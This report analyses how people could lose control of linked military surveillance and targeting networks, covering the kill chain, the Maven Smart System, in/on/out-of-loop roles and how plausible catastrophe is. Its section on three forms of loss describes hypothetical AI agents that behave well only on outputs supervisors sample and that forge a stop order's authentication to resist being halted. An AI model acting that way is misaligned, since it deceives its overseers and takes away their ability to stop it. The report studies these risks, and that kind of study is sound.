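# Losing human control over linked surveillance and weapons networks: how it could happen and how plausible it is

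## What would it mean for people to lose control of a network of sensors and weapons?

Armed forces are linking their sensors, planning software and weapons into networks that pass along data and orders with little manual handling, so a satellite image can lead to an order to fire within minutes. Commanders want these networks because they are fast and need few staff. Critics fear that the people responsible for a network could lose the ability to judge, direct or stop what it does, and that such a failure in wartime could grow into a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use words like "control" and "catastrophe" to mean quite different things.

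### One attack, step by step

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and was later extended to include "engage" and "assess". The six verbs now name the steps of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists what each step needs and produces. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also describes what the staff of an air operations centre do during this sequence.

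At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the American invasion of Iraq, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that a B-1 bomber received new orders at 2:48 and that by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. The bomber needed at most 12 minutes. People spent the other 48 minutes or so passing on information and deciding what to do with it, and a linked network shortens this part of the process.

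A truck-mounted missile launcher might turn up after the day's strike orders have gone out. Those orders normally cover 24 hours and take three or four days to prepare. To find the launcher by hand, an analyst searches images and reports and decides whether each object is a potential target, something to leave alone, or an unknown that needs another look. In a linked network, software searches first, and the analyst starts from an object it has already labelled. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how image-recognition programs at one US Army headquarters search satellite pictures for launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The detections appear to the whole staff at once in software called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

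To fix the launcher, the staff point more sensors at it until they are sure of its identity and know its position precisely enough to aim. They also estimate how long it will stay put. In a manual process, people compare a photograph with a radar return or an intercepted call. Fusion software can make these comparisons for them and present the result as a single picture. To track the launcher, a person or a machine has to keep it in view. If the track breaks, the staff must fix the launcher again, and may have to find it again first.

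In the next step, which doctrine calls "target", people decide whether to attack. They check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, clear the area of friendly forces, and get approval from the commander or a delegate. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest step. Decision software can shorten it by drawing up and ranking the options, which leaves the approving officer with a recommendation to accept or reject.

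To engage, the staff send the order to whoever will fire. Under *JP 3-60*, those people must receive and understand the order, and checks on the target's identity continue throughout the engagement. A pilot who sees a school bus beside the launcher can still hold fire, but when an uncrewed weapon receives the order as data, no one can make that judgment unless someone is watching through its camera. Finally, the staff use sensor data on the damage to assess whether to attack again. In a linked network, the result can go straight back to the list of candidate targets.

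*JP 3-60* describes finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as relying heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging depend mostly on labour and decisions. An army could therefore automate the first three steps without changing its written approval procedure, even though nearly everything the approving officer knows about the target comes from those steps.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, describes the manual process as "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". It also takes many people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. Militaries accepted less checking in exchange for speed before AI. *JP 3-60* already allows for "a much abbreviated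 coordination and approval process" when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders that compressing decisions raises risk, because there is less time to coordinate, to analyse which weapon suits the target and to keep friendly units out of the way.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation usually describe a person's role in relation to a "loop". *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the standard version. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless the supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. Scharre's example of this last arrangement is a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether it worked only after returning.

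An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. A person may supervise it (be "on the loop") or have no part in the attack. A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action for a person to approve, so the person stays, at least formally, "in the loop". Militaries have used decision-support systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-written rules and now with programs trained on data.

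Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) rightly argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people who object to "military AI" in general blur these categories, and that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. An autonomous weapon can attack the wrong target when nobody is in a position to stop it. With decision-support software, a person who could stop a wrong attack may fail to, either because of how the software frames the choice or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Banning autonomous weapons would not fix this problem with decision support.

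A linked network can contain both kinds of system, which makes terms like "in the loop" harder to apply. Decision software may nominate a launcher as a target, an officer may approve the strike, and a drone that has lost its radio link may then select the vehicle itself in the last kilometre. The officer was in the loop for the approval but not for the final selection, and may also have had no part in the finding and fixing. Even for the approval, describing the officer as "in the loop" leaves open whether they could have reached a different decision.

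### What control requires

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers who warn of losing control seldom explain what control is. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control has four requirements. Anyone in control must be able to set and change goals. They also need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever happens around them, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system must pursue aims that serve the whole.

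Each of these can fail, and most of the failures have an obvious military form. Sensing fails when the information is out of date, too coarse or consistently missing one kind of object. Decisions fail through paralysis, or when new information arrives and the plan does not change. Interventions fail when they come too late. Capacity includes reaction time, so an army may have ample means of stopping an attack but be unable to use them before it ends; Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation. They also observe that many small disturbances together can overwhelm a system that could handle each one alone.

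On this account, control is relative to a person and a level, so a battery commander may lose it while the general keeps it, or the reverse. Enough disruption can also make people lose control without any machine gaining it, so the definition does not require a superintelligent adversary.

This definition is very broad, however. If control means reliably achieving goals, then a general whose offensive gets stuck in mud has lost some of it, and the concept starts to cover most of military history. Definitions from AI policy are too narrow. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", which would leave out an officer who approves strikes all day without being able to check any of them. For weapons networks, a definition between these two works better. People lose control of a network when those responsible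 for it can no longer judge, direct or stop what it does.

Accident engineers approach the same problem more practically. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries. The method treats an organisation and its machines as a control structure, in which a controller issues commands and sensors report back. The system is safe while it stays within set limits. When it leaves them, control has been lost, even if every component worked as designed. The analyst then looks for commands that the controller failed to give when they were needed, or gave needlessly, at the wrong moment or for the wrong length of time, and asks why.

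Some of the reasons people lose control are technical. The controller may be too slow to keep up with the process, or may have an outdated idea of what the software can do. Other reasons are institutional. People may know they should switch a system off but decline to because operations or careers depend on it. Safeguards also weaken after a long run without accidents, because managers conclude that the precautions were unnecessary.

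Barrett and colleagues try the method on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to scan private chats for bomb threats. In one scenario, the human controllers see the agent making mistakes but don't correct them because they have come to rely on it. In another, the agent works out which of its outputs the supervisors will sample and behaves well only on those. Because the example is imagined, it shows how a failure could happen but not how often one does. The analysis covers a human controlling a process that contains AI. It explicitly leaves out AI that helps the controller decide, which is common in linked weapons networks, and interactions between separate systems, which such networks face in war.

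Together, the two papers and Scharre's earlier work point to four practical requirements. The people in charge need to know enough about the target, and about when the software goes wrong, to predict what the software will do. They need authority, including the freedom to refuse a recommendation without routinely being overruled or punished. They also need time, and a way to stop the attack that still works when everything else has gone badly. A cancel button that relies on a radio link does not meet this last requirement, because the link can be jammed.

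Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a human corrects it. Suppose that *N* weapons share a fault, each makes *r* wrongful attacks a minute, each attack does harm *h*, and correction takes *T* minutes. The damage is then roughly *N* × *r* × *h* × *T*, until the weapons run out of ammunition. A person in the loop should keep the number of attacks close to one, so Scharre regards human approval as a natural fail-safe. *N* is larger when weapons run copies of the same software, because a fault in one may be present in all of them.

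### Three forms of loss

The loss of control that is hardest to notice is empty approval, in which a person formally approves an attack without the time, information or freedom to judge it. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI turns processes that took hours or days into ones that take seconds. Both claims could be true and the approval could still be empty. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that commanders still make the final call, but the process beneath it moves so fast that their ability to cross-check is eroding. The Army's stated goal, as quoted by Army Times, is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would leave 3.6 seconds for each if one person took them in turn. A staff would share the load, and many of the decisions would not be strikes, so the figure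 shows why pace is a concern but doesn't measure how long anyone spends on an attack.

In runaway escalation, automated responses trigger one another faster than people can halt them. Chin and colleagues describe the everyday version, in which a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker produces a howl even though both devices are working properly. In the military version, one side's network classifies a movement as preparation for attack and disperses its launchers. The other side's network classifies the dispersal the same way and fires. Neither has malfunctioned, and supervisors on each side may understand their own system perfectly well, but they lack the time to intervene and have no authority over the other side's network.

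In a takeover, an AI system or an intruder directs the network against the wishes of those who command it. An intruder might feed in false targets or issue orders under stolen credentials. An AI system might do something similar if it is misaligned, that is, if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which such a system manipulates the authentication check so that the legitimate controller's order to stop appears to come from an impostor. They call cases like this active loss of control, because the system undermines its overseers, and contrast them with passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight. Empty approval is a passive loss, but it also makes takeover easier, because an officer who no longer examines nominations is unlikely to notice a forged one.

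### How bad is catastrophic?

The Baghdad strike of 2003 missed Saddam Hussein, whom American soldiers captured alive that December. Human Rights Watch estimated that the strike killed 18 civilians. For their families this was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but people who study large-scale risk use the word differently.

Sources differ on how much harm makes a catastrophe. In their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković drew no precise line, but wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would count as a global catastrophe, while 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models sets a much lower threshold. It counts a single incident as catastrophic if it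 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, which one bomb on a crowded building could do.

Ten million deaths is the most useful threshold for catastrophe when assessing weapons networks. A war between major powers could cross it without threatening human survival, so extinction remains a separate question. The threshold is also high enough that mistaken strikes, even terrible ones, do not by themselves show that loss of control could be catastrophic. It would take more than half a million errors on the scale of the Baghdad strike to kill 10 million people, and a thousand errors that killed 100 people each would reach one per cent of that total. Anyone who claims that loss of control could be catastrophic in this sense therefore has to explain what would multiply the harm.

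### The argument in five links

The case for taking the risk seriously can be put as follows.

1. Armed forces will go on integrating sensors, decision software and weapons.
2. This integration weakens people's power to judge, stop or refuse what the network does.
3. A serious failure occurs in such a network.
4. The failure spreads before anyone corrects it.
5. The resulting harm reaches catastrophic scale, here 10 million deaths or more.

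The three forms of loss involve different links. Empty approval is mainly a way for the second link to come about, though it contributes to the third when people approve a wrong attack. Runaway escalation would bring about the third and fourth links together, since it consists of spreading. A takeover by an intruder depends less on people's judgement having already weakened, but it still requires that they be unable to stop the network once they notice.

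The argument is a chain of five links that must all hold, so its probability is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the links before it. As an illustration, if each link had a 90 per cent chance, the whole argument would have about a 59 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. People who agree on most of the facts can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion, because one unlikely link is enough to make the whole argument unlikely.

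Sceptics can also get the arithmetic wrong. If they estimate the probability of each link separately and multiply the results, the danger will look smaller than it is, because the links share causes. For example, the speed that leaves an officer no time to judge a target also leaves no time to contain a mistake, so if the second link holds, the fourth is more likely to hold too.

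## How far have sensing, decisions and weapons been joined, and why?

The argument's first claim is that armed forces will keep joining sensors, decision software and weapons. This claim probably has more public evidence behind it than any of the other four, and most of that evidence is American. The United States has used a linked targeting system heavily in one large air campaign, but the much wider network its planners want is years from completion.

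### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, whose main builder is the data-analysis company Palantir, sits between the sensors and the units that fire. CSIS pieced together how it works from Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson, so its account is a better guide to what the software can do than to how tired staff use it in a war.

Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and the number has grown since. They include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports, many in incompatible formats. Analysts used to read one screen and retype what they saw into another system, which officials call the "swivel chair" method. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in March 2026 that his people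 had spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Image-recognition programs then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label, but this check covers only what the software has flagged. Nobody has time to look through the rest. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's satellite images. A launcher that the program misses will survive. The program may also mark a launcher but miss the clinic next door, and the analyst may then have no reason to look for a clinic.

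The detections go onto a live map, which also holds information about friendly units and civilians. Everyone who uses the map sees the same picture at the same time, which avoids many arguments about whose information is current. But because fewer people work from separate sources, fewer could notice a wrong label.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that to choose targets, commanders can have Maven list them by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Once an officer selects a target, a program proposes and ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack it, comparing how soon each could strike, how far it must travel and how much fuel it needs. Maven also suggests the direction of attack and the munition. The officer chooses an option and can order the strike from the same screen.

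After the strike, users watch the result through the same sensor feeds. Maven can also process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes, according to Klare.

In the published demonstrations, people confirm labels, pick targets, pick weapons and give orders. The software does not fire without a person's order, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. But at each step the person chooses among options the software has found, described or ranked. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS gives no error rates, and the existence of a button for correcting labels is not evidence of how often people correct the wrong ones.

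The newest component is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft plans. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude became part of Maven. Sean Batir, formerly the project's chief technology officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An unnamed official at the same agency said that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, these gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the claim deserves caution because it comes from one anonymous person and CSIS does not explain how anyone measured it.

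Language models also make Maven harder to test. Engineers can score an image program against photographs in which they already know where the launchers are. There is no similar answer sheet for a ranking by strategic importance, or for a guess about what an enemy general is planning. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, and has recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over its role.)

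### From drone video to 13,000 targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyze drone footage with computers, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced far more video than analysts could view. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. In May 2024, the Pentagon was planning for thousands of users at five commands, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later there were more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. NATO bought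 its own version in 2025.

These totals are a poor guide to how many people choose targets. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and many of the 100,000 users are presumably never involved in a strike. The spread into office work could still affect human control. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that people come to see tools as normal when a whole organisation uses them routinely, and that they may do less of their own thinking to gain speed. An officer who has trusted Maven with spare parts for a year may find it natural to trust it with targets. No study has yet shown this happening with Maven.

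The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the system's first test at this scale. The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets averaged about one every 86 seconds. One of that day's strikes hit a school in the town of Minab. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

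Armed forces usually prepare their opening strikes long in advance, so the first-day figure of 1,000 targets doesn't mean that software found, or officers judged, that many that day. The later pace is better evidence, since a force that hits hundreds of targets a day for weeks has to keep finding new ones. How much Maven contributed is uncertain. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found its exact use unclear.

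CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Central Command had already told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that new data-sharing tools let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours (GAO, *Defense Command and Control*, 2025). Both claims are about how many targets the command could handle, not how many were the right ones.

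### The wider American effort

Maven is part of a larger plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, whose goals the Pentagon set out in 2019. The plan is meant to let the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and Space Force, and eventually allies, share data from any sensor that might help and pass orders to whichever unit is best placed to act. It is a concept for guiding many purchases and has no single budget or finishing date. Each service contributes its own projects, such as the Navy's Project Overmatch and the Army's Next Generation Command and Control.

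Maven is becoming central to this effort. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system that helps commanders plan and carry out long-range strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

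The Trump administration wants to speed this up. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the name of its secretary, Pete Hegseth. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth wants the military to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers", and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

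In the strategy's most quoted line, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. He may be referring to AI systems that pursue unintended aims, or to something looser, such as software that fits badly with existing policy. Either way, he gives no evidence about the size of either risk. He also requires monthly reports on how fast each lead project deploys its software, but the public text includes no similar measure of how often the software misidentifies a target.

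President Trump followed on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders military, intelligence and other security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it revokes some Biden-era restrictions. It also calls for an update of the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, which the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks could radically alter the American approach. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed. But it keeps oversight tied to civil liberties, privacy, reliability and accountability, according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*.

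The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is at a much earlier stage. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. It would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that run American operations in a region or in a field such as space. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that the command's planners issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners say the command's mission has official approval, and they intend to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

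In December 2026 the command has a mission statement and a planning team but no permanent commander. Creating it also requires a law from Congress, although the planners note that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Its stated mission is largely to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and get cheap uncrewed systems built in large numbers. Many of those could be remotely piloted, although the command's name suggests machines that choose their own targets. Still, a headquarters whose purpose is autonomous warfare will have a lasting interest in expanding it.

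### Ukraine and China

Ukraine built its network from the bottom up while at war. Its main battlefield system, Delta, began with volunteers and was officially adopted by the military in 2023. Like Maven, it puts reports from drones, satellites, radars and observers on a shared map. The typical weapon is different, though. Small, cheap drones do much of the killing, and a pilot usually watches the target through the drone's camera until the last seconds. A Ukrainian crew may therefore see its target better than an American officer approving a cruise-missile strike from a headquarters, even though the Ukrainian equipment is far cruder.

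GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes a stopgap called C2 Fix, which the US Army put together in response to the fighting in Ukraine, using mostly commercial radios, satellite antennas and handheld devices. C2 Fix lets commanders set up and take down their headquarters quickly. Three divisions and part of a fourth have it.

China's network is much harder to assess. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" for a style of war in which AI shapes sensing, planning and attack. The matching operational concept is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, presents as China's own version of the American network or as a countermeasure to it. In 2024 China also created an Information Support Force to run its military networks.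 These are doctrines and reorganisations, and public sources contain little information about what Chinese units can do with such a network. China has also not used one in a major war, so the evidence does not support confident claims that it is ahead or behind.

### Four pressures towards less human involvement

None of these plans aims to remove people from every decision, and American officials insist that humans decide what to shoot. Four pressures still push toward removing people, and they differ in strength and in whether they could be relieved in other ways.

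Speed is the most familiar reason for joining them. A mobile launcher may move before a strike arrives, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that a force that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes its opponent obsolete. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the military case for speed is old and sound.

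Most of the early time savings from automation leave human judgement intact. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes, of which people spend 50 moving and comparing data and 10 thinking about whether to attack. If software makes the data work ten times faster, the total falls to 15 minutes, and people still have 10 minutes to think. But thinking now takes up two-thirds of the time instead of one-sixth, and even perfect data software could save only another five minutes. A commander who wants to go faster than that has to cut into the time for judgement, so success in automating the data work, which is harmless, creates demand for dangerous automation of the decision to attack.

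The second pressure is jamming. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. An enemy who jams the signal cuts the pilot off, often just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. Both sides in Ukraine have fitted some drones with software that tracks a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone into it without a radio link. The pilot still chooses the target when the software handles only this final approach. If designers extend the software so that the drone can search an area and pick a vehicle itself, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon.

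Jamming does not make that step inevitable, because engineers can sometimes protect the human link instead of removing it. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect, so the pilot keeps control all the way to the target. The fibre limits range and can snag or break. It works for short-range attacks but would be little use to a jet or a large swarm.

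A shortage of people is another reason to link sensing, decisions and weapons. Members of the XVIII Airborne Corps, where about 20 people now do targeting work that once took 2,000, told GAO that their team had processed 55 targets a day during one operation and might reach 5,000 a day with more advanced AI. If 20 people handled 5,000 targets a day around the clock, with half on duty at any time and one person per target, each target would get just under three minutes. That is enough time to look at a picture and read a summary, but not to call someone to check whether the summary is out of date.

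Drones add to the staff shortage, because an army that buys hundreds of thousands of them cannot train a pilot for each. But the shortage is partly a choice. A headquarters that needs 1,980 fewer analysts could assign a hundred of them to check the machine's output and still be far smaller than before. Whether it does depends on budgets and on what commanders get credit for.

The last pressure is fear of falling behind a rival. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in his January strategy and states that "speed wins". GAO reports a Pentagon view that the United States could fall significantly behind countries that can use AI on their data if its own data stay locked in separate systems. According to Demarest, American officials presented an early version of their joint network in February 2024 as a signal to China. Chinese planners had good reason to see it that way.

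Unlike the other pressures, this fear doesn't depend on the rival having anything that works. Officers can see a jammed drone or an empty desk, but each government's belief about the other's network rests largely on speeches, exercises and secret estimates. A government that overestimates its rival will hurry just as much as one that is right. Neither government has a good way to reassure the other, because neither will let the other inspect its targeting software.

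Competition can also favour caution, because a network that hits the wrong things, or that soldiers don't trust, is no advantage. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, arguing that the Pentagon should treat responsible AI as the same thing as AI that works in operations. This is persuasive for faults that show up quickly in combat, such as drones that miss. It is weaker for faults that do the attacker little immediate harm, including targets the attacker never learns were wrong, and for rare failures that don't appear until a crisis.

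### How unfinished the integration is

The more ambitious American plan, to build a joint network, is going badly compared with Maven. GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the network was at an early stage. Two years later, after interviewing all 11 combatant commands, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its spending on the network or measuring its progress. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their own projects fitted in, and at least eight commands had large data-sharing systems of their own. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded the idea behind the original slogan, connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter", as unrealistic and unhelpful.

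Some of the obstacles are technical. Contractors have built weapons and software with proprietary interfaces that other companies' products cannot use, and several officials feared that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on a single supplier of AI software. Getting permission to share data is a harder problem. Operational data is often highly classified, each classification label restricts it to certain networks, and staff find the labels difficult to change even when they are clearly too strict. Intelligence agencies often keep their data to themselves. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but it cannot put them on the same network if they have no agreement with each other.

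In April 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share lessons from experiments, and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon partly accepted the first recommendation and accepted the other two. GAO lists all three as open, meaning it has not yet confirmed any action on them.

The Army's part of the network is further along, though not as far as its publicity suggests. After about 10,000 soldiers took part in a ten-day trial in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) declared Next Generation Command and Control ready to scale. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials also conceded that some of the prototype might not move forward. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but a GAO audit published three weeks later found that it had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the equipment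 when, and no estimate of the total cost. The Army had identified costs of about $3.3 billion through fiscal year 2026.

Army testers judged the radio and satellite links resilient in trials early in 2026, but noted that the trials had not pushed them to full capacity. They left simulated jamming and broken connections between the data system and the cloud for later events. This gap matters because a war with China or Russia would bring both conditions. In such a war, a network that works only with good links would either fail, returning the work to people, or keep running on stale data. The second outcome is more dangerous because operators may see no difference on their screens.

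Even Maven has limits. At the conference Harper covered, Mazol said secure computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres. Better targeting software also does not increase the supply of missiles, and Stanley doubted at the same event that American supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for months or years.

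These gaps somewhat reduce the risk of losing control. A mistake can't spread automatically between two systems that don't exchange data, and an analyst who has to retype coordinates might notice that they are odd. But nobody designed the gaps as safeguards, and the Pentagon is trying to close them. Under the January strategy, officials who refuse data requests from the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. The rule targets one of the main barriers that GAO had described nine months earlier, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether that barrier was also preventing problems.

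Connections between sensing and decision-making exist in American headquarters and are growing quickly, but connections between decision software and weapons remain patchy across the services. The first step in the argument therefore looks strong as a forecast of where things are heading, but much weaker as a claim that a single, seamless network already exists or will by 2030.

The Pentagon's supervision of AI has grown more slowly than its use of it. Oliverio reports that GAO found the department's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that the division had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

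## Does a person who approves each strike still control it?

American commanders usually answer critics of targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argued in September 2024 that this arrangement would break down in a major war. Their essay compares the approving officer to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. She and a friend fall behind and hide the chocolates they haven't wrapped in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got past them and orders the belt to run faster.

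In Hill and Gerras's account, more sensors and more uncrewed weapons produce more decisions, but staff have no extra time to make them, so a queue forms. By the time an officer gets to a recommendation, the information behind it is out of date, and the delay disrupts the timing of other parts of the operation. The officer can ask for help, give up or improvise. Hill and Gerras predict improvisation, because they expect help to be scarce when everyone needs it at once, and they think military culture makes giving up unlikely.

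An officer might bundle decisions, such as by approving an attack on a column of forty vehicles without judging each one. The army would still describe that officer as in the loop, even though the software had decided which vehicles belonged to the column. Or the officer might defer to the software and skip required checks. The officer might also change the software's settings without permission to lower the priority of some decisions, extend deadlines, get summaries instead of full reports, or let the software settle more cases by itself. Hill and Gerras expect such habits to persist because they seem to work. They also expect them to cause trouble far from the officer, because linked networks have tight coupling, which leaves little time or slack to catch an error before it spreads.

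Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons which kill without human approval are probably inevitable, though people who want slower targeting could also use their argument. War Room, the college's online journal, promoted a podcast with them under the line "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." Hill and Gerras offer no measurements, and their main military evidence is two quotations from Israeli officers. Their argument is weakest where they quickly dismiss help, because how much help is available depends on how many people an army assigns to the job.

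### How many people careful review would take

A realistic workload is about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as on the first day of the war with Iran. The number of reviewers who must be on duty equals the number of targets multiplied by the time each review takes, divided by the time available.

| Review time per target | Total work | Reviewers on duty | People needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
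| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for part of the day | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | about 7, round the clock | about 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | about 83, round the clock | 250 |

At five seconds each, one person could get through the whole list in 83 minutes. Five seconds is the minimum that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set for attacks by autonomous weapons.

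A review staff of 250 is large, but it is an eighth of the 2,000 people who did comparable targeting work in 2003. Even at 5,000 targets a day, the rate that members of the XVIII Airborne Corps hope to reach with better AI, two hours of review per target would take 1,250 people. At this scale, then, an army chooses how long officers spend on each target when it decides how many people will review them, and one that allows 20 seconds has chosen to assign its people to other work.

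Adding reviewers shortens the queue but does little to shorten each review, so it doesn't help when a target will leave before the review ends. If a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, nobody can give it a two-hour check, whether the headquarters has 83 reviewers or 8,000. Peaks also increase the staff needed. If 1,000 targets all arrived within one hour, giving each just ten minutes of review in that hour would take 167 people. If every decision were a strike, meeting the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with two-hour reviews would take 2,000 people on duty at a time and 6,000 in all.

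Reviewers also need ways to check a proposed strike, such as a fresh drone picture or a linguist who can listen again to an intercepted call. Once those run out, additional staff can only spend longer looking at the same information. If one commander insists on personally approving every strike, extra reviewers do not give that commander more time.

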